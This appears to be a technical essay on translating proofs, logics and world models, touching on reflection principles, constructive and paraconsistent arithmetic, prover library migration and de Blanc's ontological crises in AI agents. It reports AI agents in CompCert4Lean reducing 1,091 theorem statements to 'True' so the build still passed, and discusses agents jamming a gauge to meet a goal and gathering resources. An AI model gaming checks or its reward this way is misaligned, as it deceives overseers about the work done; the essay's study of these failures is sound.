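People who accept Peano arithmetic usually also believe that it is consistent, although this doesn't follow from its axioms. The philosopher Walter Dean gave the name "implicit commitment thesis" to the view that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms don't imply. If this is right, anyone with good reason to use T₀ also has good reason to move on to T₁, T₂ and beyond.

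A common argument for the thesis is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so all the theorems are true. Brauer objects that this argument needs a theory of truth as an extra assumption, and argues from certainty instead. Someone is mathematically certain of a statement if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose a person is certain of T's axioms but doubts its soundness schema, "if T proves P, then P". The doubt requires a plausible scenario in which T proves a false P. At least one axiom would also be false in that scenario, and the person has no grounds for doubting any of them. Certainty about T therefore extends to its soundness schema, then to the schema for the stronger theory that includes it, and so on.

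Brauer requires a description of the axioms that the person can recognize and accept, which excludes descriptions like "the usual axioms, plus 0 = 1 if the tank ever overflows". Brauer also doubts that the argument works for theories people accept with much less than certainty. Theories with large-cardinal axioms are probably among these.

Łełyk and Nicolai derive a commitment to uniform reflection from two modest-looking principles:

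- Theories whose proofs one can easily convert into each other carry the same commitments.
- If a very weak arithmetic verifies that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms, then accepting the theory commits one to "for every n, A(n)".

For any particular number p, T can prove "if p codes a proof of P, then P". If p does code a proof of P, T proves P, and if not, T proves that it doesn't. Adding all these statements to T as axioms therefore doesn't change what T proves or, by the principle about convertible proofs, its commitments. The other principle then gives "for every p, if p codes a proof of P, then P", which is the soundness schema. The same argument with P(n) in place of P gives uniform reflection.

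For theories such as Peano arithmetic, one can satisfy either principle alone without accepting any new theorem about numbers, so the extra strength comes from combining them. A skeptic might well reject the step from all the single cases to "for every n", because Gödel's theorem depends on the gap between the two.

Dean objects that a person can have a coherent reason for accepting a theory without that reason supporting anything stronger. Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, discusses one such position, first-orderism. On this view, Peano arithmetic captures everything one can see to be true from the concept of a whole number alone. It may also be consistent, but the reasons for believing so come from elsewhere. Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof, for example, uses induction along an ordinal called ε₀, while Peano arithmetic can justify such induction only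 for smaller ordinals. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) locates the remaining reliance on infinitary reasoning in the justification of this induction. Brauer concedes that first-orderism undermines the fully general thesis, but defends a slightly weaker one.

Colclough looks for a compromise, building on work by Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza. Accepting a theory might commit one to new statements in a richer language with a word for "true", but these statements would imply no new theorems about numbers. This may reconcile the philosophers, but it wouldn't help a gate that needs stronger axioms, because with such a conservative extension the gate would approve the same code as before.

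A machine whose policy is to adopt its own consistency as an axiom needs axioms that are more than consistent. If its axioms are sound, the new one is true and the system stays sound. But T* proves that T is inconsistent, and therefore that T* is too, so adding the axiom "T* is consistent" to T* would make it inconsistent. Before that change, a gate using T* with a correct model would never have accepted code that later overfilled the tank, as long as it had to prove that code safe. After the change, it could accept any code.

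## From classical to constructive logic: which theorems survive translation

When a system removes one of its inference rules, some of its theorems may lose their proofs. The best-studied example is removing the law of excluded middle, which lets a proof assert "A or not A" for any sentence A. Peano arithmetic without this law is called Heyting arithmetic.

The remaining logic is constructive, which means that its proofs must produce whatever they claim exists. Manighetti (2016), in *Computational interpretations of Markov's principle*, sets out the usual reading:

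- A proof of "A or B" contains a proof of A or a proof of B.
- A proof of "there is an x with A(x)" contains such an x and a proof of A(x).
- A proof of "if A, then B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- "Not A" means that A leads to a contradiction.

In constructive logic, asserting "A or not A" for every A would require a method for settling every question, and nobody has one. A system might still prefer this logic because its proofs can be turned into programs. For example, a constructive proof that every request for water has a safe valve setting yields a program that finds the setting.

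### The Gödel–Gentzen translation

In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen each found a way to turn every theorem of Peano arithmetic into a theorem of Heyting arithmetic. The table gives Gentzen's version, where Aᵍ is the translation of A.

| Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| s = t | s = t |
| not A | not Aᵍ |
| A and B | Aᵍ and Bᵍ |
| if A, then B | if Aᵍ, then Bᵍ |
| for every x, A(x) | for every x, Aᵍ(x) |
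| A or B | not (not Aᵍ and not Bᵍ) |
| there is an x with A(x) | not (for every x, not Aᵍ(x)) |

Only the last two rows change anything. "A or B" becomes "A and B are not both false", and "there is an x" becomes "it is impossible that no x works". Equations can stay as they are because Heyting arithmetic can settle any equation between particular numbers by calculation. Moschovakis (2021) notes in *Calibrating the negative interpretation* that Gödel's version also rewrote "if A, then B" as "not (A and not B)".

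If Peano arithmetic proves A, Heyting arithmetic proves Aᵍ. We can show this by translating the old proof line by line. The law of excluded middle, "A or not A", becomes "not (not Aᵍ and not not Aᵍ)". This only denies a contradiction, so Heyting arithmetic can prove it. Each induction axiom becomes another induction axiom. The rule that leads from P and "if P, then Q" to Q becomes a step from Pᵍ and "if Pᵍ, then Qᵍ" to Qᵍ. Proof by contradiction still works for translated sentences, because each of them follows from its own double negation. *Computational expressivity of (circular) proofs with fixed points* (2023) lists this property for a stronger arithmetic.

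The sentence 0 = 1 is its own translation. If Peano arithmetic proved it, Heyting arithmetic would too, so either both systems are consistent or neither is. Giving up excluded middle therefore offers no protection against a contradiction in arithmetic.

### Claims that carry over unchanged

The claim that a tank's level never exceeds 10 has the form "for every n, f(n) = 0", where f is a simple program that outputs 0 if, whatever the controller has chosen so far, the level at step n is at most 10. This sentence contains no "or" and no "there is", so the translation leaves it unchanged, and Heyting arithmetic proves it if Peano arithmetic does.

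An always-eventually claim has the form "for every request x, there is a step y with f(x, y) = 0". The translated claim is only that, for every x, it is impossible that no y works. Recovering the original claim requires Markov's principle, that a search ends if it cannot go on forever. The Russian school of constructive mathematics accepted this principle, but other constructive mathematicians objected that such a search might take longer than the universe will last. Manighetti explains that constructive logic can't prove the principle in general.

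Harvey Friedman found a way around this, which *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) summarizes. Let φ be the sentence "there is a y with f(x, y) = 0", and write ⊥ for a contradiction, so that "not φ" means "if φ, then ⊥".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves φ. By the Gödel–Gentzen translation, Heyting arithmetic proves "if (if φ, then ⊥), then ⊥".
2. Choose any sentence A, and replace every basic formula B in a theorem of Heyting arithmetic, including ⊥, with "B or A". As long as the variables don't clash, the result is also a theorem. Constructive logic assumes only one special thing about ⊥, which is that every sentence follows from it, and every altered sentence does follow from A.
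3. Now choose φ itself as A. The contradiction ⊥ becomes "⊥ or φ", which is equivalent to φ. The sentence φ becomes "there is a y with f(x, y) = 0 or φ", which is also equivalent to φ.
4. The theorem in step 1 therefore becomes "if (if φ, then φ), then φ".
5. "If φ, then φ" is trivial, so Heyting arithmetic proves φ.

Peano arithmetic is thus a conservative extension of Heyting arithmetic for always-eventually claims, a fact that *Prenex normal form theorems in semi-classical arithmetic* (2020) calls well known. Friedman used the same technique for much stronger pairs of systems, including the set theory ZF and a constructive counterpart, according to *Existential witness extraction in classical realizability and via a negative translation* (2011). A gate that requires only proofs that the tank never overflows and that every request eventually gets water could therefore drop excluded middle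 and still accept the same code, and a program could convert the old proofs.

### A theorem that is lost

Suppose the tank's controller starts a program p, waits x steps and then opens the inlet. The risk is 1 if p is still running when the inlet opens and 0 if it has finished. Consider the claim that for every setting p, there is an operating point x such that no other point has a lower risk.

Peano arithmetic can prove this, using the fact that p either finishes or doesn't. If p finishes, the controller can wait until then, and the risk is 0. If p never finishes, every waiting time has a risk of 1, so none is better than any other. The same holds for any risk measured in whole numbers. *Learning, Realizability and Games in Classical Arithmetic* (2010) gives a proof by induction, which amounts to starting at any point and moving to a less risky one as long as one exists. Whole numbers can't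 decrease forever, so the moves must end.

Heyting arithmetic can't prove the claim. Stephen Kleene made the idea that proofs are programs precise by defining what it means for a program to "realize" a sentence, and every theorem of Heyting arithmetic has such a program. Two parts of the definition, which Manighetti gives in full, matter for this claim:

- A program realizes "for every p, A(p)" if, for any given p, it outputs something that realizes A(p).
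- A pair realizes "there is an x with A(x)" if it consists of a number x and something that realizes A(x).

A proof of the claim would therefore yield a program M that computes, for any program p, a waiting time x with the lowest possible risk. One could then run p for x steps. If p is still running, the risk at x is 1, and since no waiting time has a lower risk, p never finishes. M would thus let us determine whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable. *Commutative algebra* (2016), a textbook of constructive methods, uses the same theorem to explain why some classical principles assume more knowledge than any machine could have.

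Friedman's argument fails because the claim contains another "for every" after "there is". In step 3, φ would become "there is an x such that for every y, either x is at least as good as y or φ". Constructive logic can't in general move φ outside "for every y", because doing so would require knowing in advance which of the two alternatives holds for all y.

Heyting arithmetic still proves the translated claim, that it is impossible for every waiting time to have a better one. This proof doesn't show how long the controller should wait, but neither did the classical one. An engineer could also settle for a waiting time at least as good as any other up to a million steps. Heyting arithmetic can prove that one exists, because a program can compare them all.

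### A logic that tolerates contradictions

In classical logic, a contradiction proves every statement. Given both A and "not A", one can infer "A or B" from A, then infer B from "A or B" and "not A", whatever B is. This is dangerous for a controller whose sensors disagree. Constructive logic doesn't help, since it permits both steps. Paraconsistent logics, which tolerate contradictions, usually reject the second step.

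In the Logic of Paradox, which the philosopher Graham Priest proposed in 1979, a sentence can be true, false or both. An inference is valid if the conclusion is at least true (either true or both) whenever all the premises are. If A is both true and false and B is only false, then "A or B" and "not A" are at least true but B is not, so B does not follow from them.

Now take a simple safety argument for the tank:

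1. The inlet valve is stuck, or the level stays at or below 10.
2. The inlet valve is not stuck.
3. Therefore, the level stays at or below 10.

Suppose one test finds that the valve is stuck, another finds that it isn't, and the system accepts both results. Lines 1 and 2 can then both count as true while the level is at 12. Line 3 no longer follows from them, even on days when the tests agree, because a valid rule has to work in every case.

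Adding the premise "the valve is not both stuck and not stuck" doesn't help, because in Priest's logic this sentence is true even when the valve counts as both. Some other contradiction-tolerant logics have a separate symbol for "there is no contradiction about A", and adding this as a premise makes the argument valid again. Someone then has to establish such a premise for every sentence the safety argument relies on.

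All sentences that are true by classical logic alone, including "A or not A", survive in Priest's logic. But a system that switches to it can no longer draw some of the conclusions it used to draw from premises about the tank. It can't even infer Q from P and "if P, then Q" if "if P, then Q" only means "not P or Q".

### Translating between logics in general

Each of these cases needed its own argument. In the 1970s and 1980s, as computer scientists began to use more and more logics, Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall looked for a theory that would cover all of them. They called a logic in this general sense an institution. Knapp, Mossakowski and Roggenbach (2014), in *An Institutional Framework for Heterogeneous Formal Development in UML*, describe its four parts:

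- signatures, each of which is a vocabulary, such as the words "empty" and "full"
- sentences in each vocabulary, such as "not full"
- models, each of which is a possible situation that gives the words a meaning
- a satisfaction relation, which determines which sentences are true in which models

An institution must also meet the satisfaction condition, which *Integrating deduction and model finding in a language independent setting* (Lopez Pombo and Martinez Suñé, 2022) explains as the requirement that truth doesn't depend on notation. Suppose a new vocabulary has the word "brimming" instead of "full". We can translate "not full" as "not brimming", and we can turn any model of the new vocabulary into a model of the old one by giving "full" the meaning that "brimming" has there. The condition requires that "not brimming" is true in the original model exactly when "not full" is true in the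 model made from it. *Introducing H, an institution-based formal specification and verification language* (Diaconescu, 2019) reports an informal thesis that any logic fits the definition of an institution, but adds that one should take it "with a grain of salt".

A comorphism connects two different logics. It translates sentences from the old logic to the new one and models in the opposite direction. Suppose the old logic has only the words "empty" and "full", joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the new logic is arithmetic with a number for the level. The translation α turns "empty" into "the level is 0" and "full" into "the level is at least 10". The map β turns a new model, such as a tank with a level of 7, into the old model in which "empty" and "full" are both false. For every old sentence φ and every new model M, a comorphism must satisfy this condition:

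α(φ) is true in M if and only if φ is true in β(M)

Consequences therefore carry over. Suppose φ follows from a set of assumptions Γ in the old logic, meaning that φ is true in every old model where all of Γ is true.

1. Take any new model M in which the translations of Γ are true.
2. By the condition, Γ is true in the old model β(M).
3. Since φ follows from Γ, φ is also true in β(M).
4. By the condition again, α(φ) is true in M.

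So α(φ) follows from the translations of Γ in the new logic. This can't hold merely because the translation makes everything true, since α(φ) is true in every new model only if φ is true in every old model that β produces.

The converse determines whether one can trust the new logic's prover to answer questions about the old specification. Suppose α(φ) follows from the translations of Γ, and take an old model in which Γ is true. If this model is β(M) for some M, then the translations of Γ are true in M, so α(φ) is too, and therefore φ is true in the old model. This argument works only for old models that β produces, so the converse holds if β produces all of them. *Asymmetric combination of logics is functorial* (2016) calls a comorphism with this property conservative.

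The comorphism for the tank is not conservative. The old logic has a model in which the tank is both empty and full, so "the tank is not both empty and full" doesn't follow from the old logic. The new logic proves the translation of that sentence, because no number is both 0 and at least 10. The new theorem is true of real tanks. But if "empty" and "full" were two warning lights, a fault could switch on both, and a proof in the new logic would not cover that case.

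The theory also covers at least part of the move to constructive logic. Valery Glivenko proved in 1929 that, in logic without "for every" and "there is", a sentence is a classical theorem exactly when its double negation is a constructive theorem. *An abstract approach to Glivenko's theorem* (Pinto and Mariano, 2016) derives this from a map between two institutions.

### Moving proof libraries between provers

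People who move proofs from one prover to another often take a shorter route than Gödel and Gentzen did. They leave the sentences roughly as they are and add the missing axioms to the new system. HOL Light's logic includes excluded middle, while Rocq's basic logic is constructive. Blanqui and Gontard (2026), in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, translated more than 20,000 theorems from HOL Light to Rocq with three added axioms:

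- Two functions are equal if they give equal outputs for all inputs.
- Two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- If something with a given property exists, one can pick such a thing and use it.

Together, the three axioms imply excluded middle. Blanqui and Gontard warn that it isn't obvious that Rocq remains consistent with them. Older versions did not, and the wish to use such axioms was one of the main reasons Rocq's logic changed in version 8.0. A translation into an older version would have produced valid proofs in an inconsistent system.

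The translation goes through Dedukti, a language for expressing the rules of many different logics, so each prover needs only one translation in and one out, instead of a separate translation for every other prover. HOL Light's proofs are huge because they spell out even trivial steps, such as renaming a variable. HOL Light took two and a half hours to check and record its main library of analysis. The translated proofs filled 91 gigabytes, and Rocq took 21 hours to check them on a computer with 32 threads. An earlier version of the tools could not get them through the checker. The published package therefore contains only the definitions and theorems, along with a script for generating and checking the proofs again. People who install the package without running the script are trusting that someone else has checked the proofs.

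A correct translation may still be useless. HOL Light and Rocq construct the real numbers differently, so a direct translation gives theorems about a copy of HOL Light's numbers inside Rocq. To get theorems about Rocq's own real numbers, Blanqui and Gontard had to prove that the two constructions match. They did the same for lists, sets, limits and many other notions, in about 8,000 lines of proof. Their automation handled 71 of 72 recursive functions and 5 of 6 data types, and they did the other two by hand. The method can replace only named objects. HOL Light has no name for the complex numbers, which it treats as pairs of reals, so the translation can't automatically replace them with Rocq's.

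Translating from Rocq to HOL Light is much harder. In Rocq, a type can depend on a value, as in "list of length n", and removing such types is an open problem in general. Lean has the same kind of types, but Dedukti can express them. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) translates a large subset of Lean into Dedukti, and another tool can reduce the rest of Lean to that subset. The paper also describes a gap between Lean's written rules and the checker that applies them. No program can always determine whether two expressions are equal under those rules, so the checker uses an approximation. It may accept that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to establish that A equals C.

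AI agents can also rebuild the proofs from scratch. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, with a proof in Rocq that the compiled program behaves as the source program allows. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved CompCert's core to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents in parallel. The agents turned 149,038 lines of Rocq into 391,963 lines of Lean and proved all 4,908 recorded obligations. Lean's three standard axioms replaced the four, including excluded middle, that CompCert had assumed in Rocq.

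Lean checked every proof but could not check whether the theorems still had their original meaning. The first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove, so the code still compiled. A later error was harder to see. A theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two assumptions about the number format, because Lean drops background assumptions that a statement doesn't mention. The agents noticed the error when they found a counterexample to the theorem they were trying to prove.

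Wang and colleagues have no formal proof that the Lean and Rocq versions are equivalent, so they rely on repeated reviews and on tests. In the tests, both compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs compared at the higher optimization level. The final theorem guarantees that the new compiler is correct if the Lean descriptions of C and of the processor's assembly language are right, and so is the rest of the trusted base, even if the agents misread some of the definitions in between.

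*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) measured how often such errors of meaning occur when language models translate without review. Five models, including GPT-5.5, had one attempt at each translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. The best success rate was 29.1% for statements and 10.5% for full proofs. Lean accepted 322 translated statements of competition problems, but an automatic check could show only 174 (54%) to be equivalent to the reference version. Some of the others may also be correct, since the check can miss equivalences. Agents that can retry and review each other's work do far better, as CompCert4Lean shows. Even so, a gate that installs a new prover would still need to compare the old and new statements as well as check the proofs.

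### Accepting a rule and using it

In all of these transfers, the target prover already had its inference rules in its code. In 1974, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no one can adopt certain rules without already using them. According to *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023), Kripke drew on a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion.

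Romina Padró named this the adoption problem. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Padró defines adoption as accepting a principle and, as a result, starting to reason in accordance with it. Some basic principles can't be adopted in this sense by anyone who doesn't already reason in accordance with them, and anyone who does has no need to adopt them.

*On the Adoption Problem and Meta-Logical Monism* (2022) discusses Padró's example of Harry, who has never inferred anything about a particular case from a statement about all cases. Harry hears that every tank leaks but doesn't conclude that this tank leaks. A friend explains that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and Harry believes it. But to apply this to "every tank leaks", Harry must go from a claim about all universal statements to a conclusion about that one, which is the kind of step Harry can't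 take.

The same thing happens in a proof checker that lacks the rule for deriving Q from P and "if P, then Q". Adding the axiom "if P and (if P, then Q), then Q" doesn't let the checker derive Q from those two premises, because getting Q from the axiom requires the missing rule.

Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that no significant revision of logic runs into the adoption problem. This seems right for excluded middle. A system can give it up by no longer using it, and a system that has the two basic rules can take it back by accepting each sentence "A or not A" as an axiom. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, denies that the problem makes logic unrevisable. *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (2025) traces the problem to Harry's not understanding the word "every" and suggests he could learn it through practice, such as a game of seeking and finding objects.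 Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think that Kripke's version rests on assumptions one can resist, but they argue that many basic principles face a related difficulty and that Kripke was therefore close to right.

Unlike Harry, a machine can write the missing rule directly into its own checker, as Milawa's switch command does. Accepting the fidelity claim doesn't change how Milawa checks proofs until the kernel starts running the new checker. The code that makes the switch is therefore part of the trusted base, and an axiom can't replace it.

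## De Blanc's agents: a goal stated in a world model that is replaced

A system that replaces its ontology may have nothing left for an old goal or safety condition to refer to, whereas a theorem about the real numbers is still about them after someone translates it from HOL Light to Rocq. De Blanc (2011) named this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it can no longer evaluate its goal until something translates the goal into the new terms.

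*Ontology identification* has a similar example about diamonds. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics build an AI to make diamonds, and its model treats carbon atoms as basic elements. When the AI discovers protons and neutrons, it has to decide what counts as carbon. The programmers couldn't have told it whether carbon-14 qualifies, because they had never heard of isotopes.

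The same thing can happen to a safety proof. When the tank's controller switches to a model with only mass and temperature, its old proof about the level is still valid. But the controller now chooses its actions with the new model, and the proof doesn't cover those choices until someone defines "level" in the new model's terms.

A goal that refers only to sensor readings avoids the crisis, because replacing the model doesn't change the readings. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since the people who build an agent care about its environment, and the agent may manipulate the signal rather than change the environment. A controller with the goal "the gauge never shows more than 10" could meet it by jamming the gauge.

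### Maps between two models

De Blanc's procedure works for finite-state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then produces a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on the new state.

One can write such a model as a set of matrices, each with one column per state. For each action x, each column of the matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of the possible next states, and each column of the matrix A lists the probabilities of the possible readings. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and readings.

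The utility function U assigns a number to each old state. To extend it to the new states, de Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. If φ assigns a new state a 70% probability of "full" and a 30% probability of "empty", and these have utilities of 1 and 0, the new state has a utility of 0.7.

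The map should depend only on how the models behave and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, it should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. De Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and chooses the two together so that each model can simulate the other:

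- Translating a new state into the old model, acting there and translating back should give the new model's prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ.
- The same should hold in the other direction, so φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.
- The translated states should produce the right readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero if the two are equal, and infinite if q rules out something that can happen. Write D(P‖Q) for the sum of the divergences between the columns of two matrices. The best pair of maps minimizes this total:

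Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two sensor terms printed in de Blanc's paper contain an extra map that makes the matrix sizes mismatched, but the accompanying text describes the version above.

### A corridor with one more square

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

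A program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total. The best result of ten runs was:

| New square | Matching old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end, as most people would expect.

In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 71.5% and to new square 3 with probability 27.0%. It sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 71.5% and to new square 3 with probability 28.3%. The map can't leave out new square 3, the middle square, because the old model would then assign zero probability to the agent arriving there, which would make the divergence infinite.

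The match is only approximate. Suppose the agent is on new square 3 and moves right. In the new model, it arrives at new square 4. Translated into the old model, the agent starts on old square 2 or 3 and arrives at old square 3 or 4. Translating back gives new square 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 36%.

The agent keeps its goal, but some of what it could prove in the old model no longer holds in the new one. In the old model, one can prove that three moves to the right always take the agent from the left end to the right end. In the new model, three moves take it only to square 4, which φ translates as old square 3, so it doesn't reach the right end. A comorphism between logics preserves consequences because its translation matches truth exactly, and de Blanc's maps don't guarantee an exact match.

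A further problem arises when a safety condition forbids the agent from ever entering old square 3. New square 4 is then clearly forbidden, but new square 3 is 49.6% forbidden. An agent that maximizes expected utility can use that number, but a proof that the agent never enters a forbidden square requires each square to be either forbidden or not, so somebody has to choose a cutoff.

### Where the procedure fails

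The program found several solutions that no small change could improve, so the best result from ten runs may not be the best possible. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also doesn't handle continuous quantities, steps of different lengths, or new sensors.

Two maps may also be equally good. Suppose a tank's overflow pipe leads either to the garden or to the cellar, and neither the gauge readings nor the effects of the valves depend on which. The old utility function penalizes an overflow only if the pipe leads to the cellar. The new model also has two kinds of pipe, P and Q, and its builder has set it to P. Matching P with "cellar" gives the same total as matching it with "garden", but the first map makes the controller avoid overflows, while the second gives them no penalty. One suggested remedy is to prefer utility functions that treat symmetric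 states alike. The controller would then apply half the penalty in both cases, which keeps some caution but isn't what the owner wanted.

The corridor has a mild version of this problem. If you reverse left and right, de Blanc's pair of maps becomes a slightly different pair with the same total.

A new state may have no counterpart in the old model. Suppose the new model includes a cracked tank, with the gauge at zero and the water on the floor. The probabilities in each column of φ must add up to 1, so φ has to match this state to old states even if none of them fits. The closest is probably "empty", which the old utility function rates as perfectly safe. The total would be high, which might serve as a warning, but de Blanc's procedure has no threshold at which the agent stops and asks for help.

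The lack of a counterpart can also affect the goal itself. For example, someone who does many things to please their ancestors might come to believe that the dead are not around to be pleased. This person might then give up those activities, keep them for their own sake, or continue to honor the ancestors in some more abstract sense. Comparing how well the two world models predict events doesn't help with this choice.

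De Blanc suggests that programmers might specify a family of possible models and translate the utility function into each one before they turn the agent on. They could then inspect the translations for mistakes like the cracked tank, although this wouldn't cover a model that nobody had thought of.

### What happens when the translation goes wrong

Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of advanced AI, has informally classified the ways in which an ontological crisis could damage an AI's goals:

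| Result of the crisis | Likelihood or chance of detection | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility is scrambled, and it can't influence it | Unclear how likely | Low |
| Its utility is scrambled, but it can influence it | People may notice | Very high |
| Its utility is the old one plus a lot of noise | Hard to notice | Maximal |
| Its utility is the old one plus a little noise | Some precautions may still work | High |

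Armstrong considers the noisy cases so dangerous because human values are complicated and people may not notice that the AI's goal has changed. The tank's ten-kilogram limit is a small example, since no test with cold water would reveal the mistake.

The low ratings are open to doubt. An AI that seems unable to influence its utility might gather resources to find out whether it really can't, or act for the sake of unlikely situations in which it can. Parts of the AI might also keep running after its overall goal has become meaningless, so a routine that manages memory could keep acquiring more of it. Designers would probably have to build in a harmless shutdown.

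Another proposal is to let the agent use any model for prediction but always evaluate the results in its original ontology. This can work well for the tank. The controller predicts the mass and temperature of the water, calculates the volume from them, and applies the old limit of ten litres, which is also correct for hot water.

But this requires a formula that turns mass and temperature into a level, so the translation problem moves from the goal to the predictions. The agent must also translate every outcome it considers, which takes time. If it must also predict in the old ontology, it may become increasingly confused or have to simulate the new physics with the old concepts. The utility function would still apply unchanged, but it might not correspond to the real world as its designers intended. The cracked tank would still count as empty. Guaranteed safe AI, a later approach, also keeps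 a description of the world fixed, but puts it in a verifier outside the system.

### Repairing a representation when a plan fails

A system can also change its ontology a little at a time. Fiona McNeill and Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh built the Ontology Repair System (ORS), which changes only the part of the ontology that caused a plan to fail. In *Dynamic, automatic, first-order ontology repair by diagnosis of failed plan execution* (2007), they define an ontology as a signature, which fixes the available predicates and their arguments, and a theory, which contains the sentences the system accepts.

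Some errors are in the signature. McNeill and Bundy mention an experiment in which physics students had to say where the energy of a falling ball is when it hits the floor. The energy is in the deformation of the ball, but the students had represented the ball as a point, which can't deform, so they needed a different representation as well as a different belief.

In one of the tests, ORS acts as an assistant that submits a paper and registers its author for a conference:

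1. It sends the paper as a PostScript file. The publication agent, another program, asks whether the paper is a PDF and then refuses it.
2. ORS hadn't expected this question, so it adds "the paper is a PDF" to the conditions for sending a paper. It makes a new plan that converts the file first, and this step succeeds.
3. ORS then tries to register the author. It expects a question about whether it has enough money, which it represents as a predicate with two arguments, the owner and the amount. The registration agent's question has a third argument, "credit card".
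4. ORS adds a place for the payment method to the predicate, updates every sentence that contains it, checks that it can pay by card, and completes the registration.

ORS can also split a predicate such as "money" into "dollars" and "euros", merge predicates, change the type of an argument, and remove details. When it adds an argument, it usually lacks the right values for the old sentences, so it puts a placeholder in each and doesn't use those sentences for planning until someone fills in the value.

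How a placeholder affects a safety condition depends on how the programmer wrote the condition. Suppose a tank's controller used this method, and "level" gained an argument for temperature. If the rule were "open the inlet only if the level is below 9", the controller could no longer use it, and the inlet would stay closed. But if the controller could open the inlet by default, and "never let the level exceed 10" were a separate sentence, setting that sentence aside would remove the limit.

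McNeill and Bundy first confirmed that ORS could make every kind of repair they claimed for it. They then compared versions of large public ontologies and found that ORS could have made 38.8% of all the changes between them, or 70.8% of the changes within its scope. Edits to comments, for example, were out of scope, and so were removals of objects, because a removed object doesn't make a plan fail.

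ORS assumes that errors are independent, so it can fail when several interact. It also accepts whatever other agents tell it. This makes sense for an assistant that needs their services, but a dishonest agent could rewrite its ontology. Repairs begin only after a plan fails, which is too late for a condition that must never fail.

Bundy later applied the idea to the history of physics. According to UKRI, the British research funder, a repair plan called "Where's my stuff?" covers both the discovery of latent heat and the proposal of dark matter. In each case, measurements disagreed with a theory, and physicists concluded that their instruments had missed some heat or matter.

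### Variables that another model must contain

De Blanc's procedure finds a translation between any two models, but the translation may be bad. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a good translation is certain to exist.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, can make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, while explaining the observations with completely different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent to account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. They call this condition mediation.

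Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure exactly when her latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which means one can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

For example, suppose a tank has a gauge at each end. Each gauge shows the level in whole litres, followed by a decimal digit that is random noise. Either gauge gives the whole number of litres, and given that number, the two noise digits are independent. The level in whole litres is therefore a natural latent.

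Suppose a new controller describes the water by mass and temperature, makes the same predictions about both gauges, and treats the noise digits as independent once it knows the mass and temperature. The theorem implies that the level is a function of mass and temperature:

1. By redundancy, one can calculate the level from the first gauge alone or from the second alone, and the two results are always equal.
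2. For any fixed mass and temperature, the two gauges are independent, so the two results are independent too.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So each combination of mass and temperature has only one possible level.

This also shows that one can find the function by using the new model to calculate the whole number the gauge would show for each mass and temperature.

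To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. By the same argument with X₂ as Bob's latent, hers must also be a function of X₂.

The theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose that, given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ share at most ε_med bits of information, and that each alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

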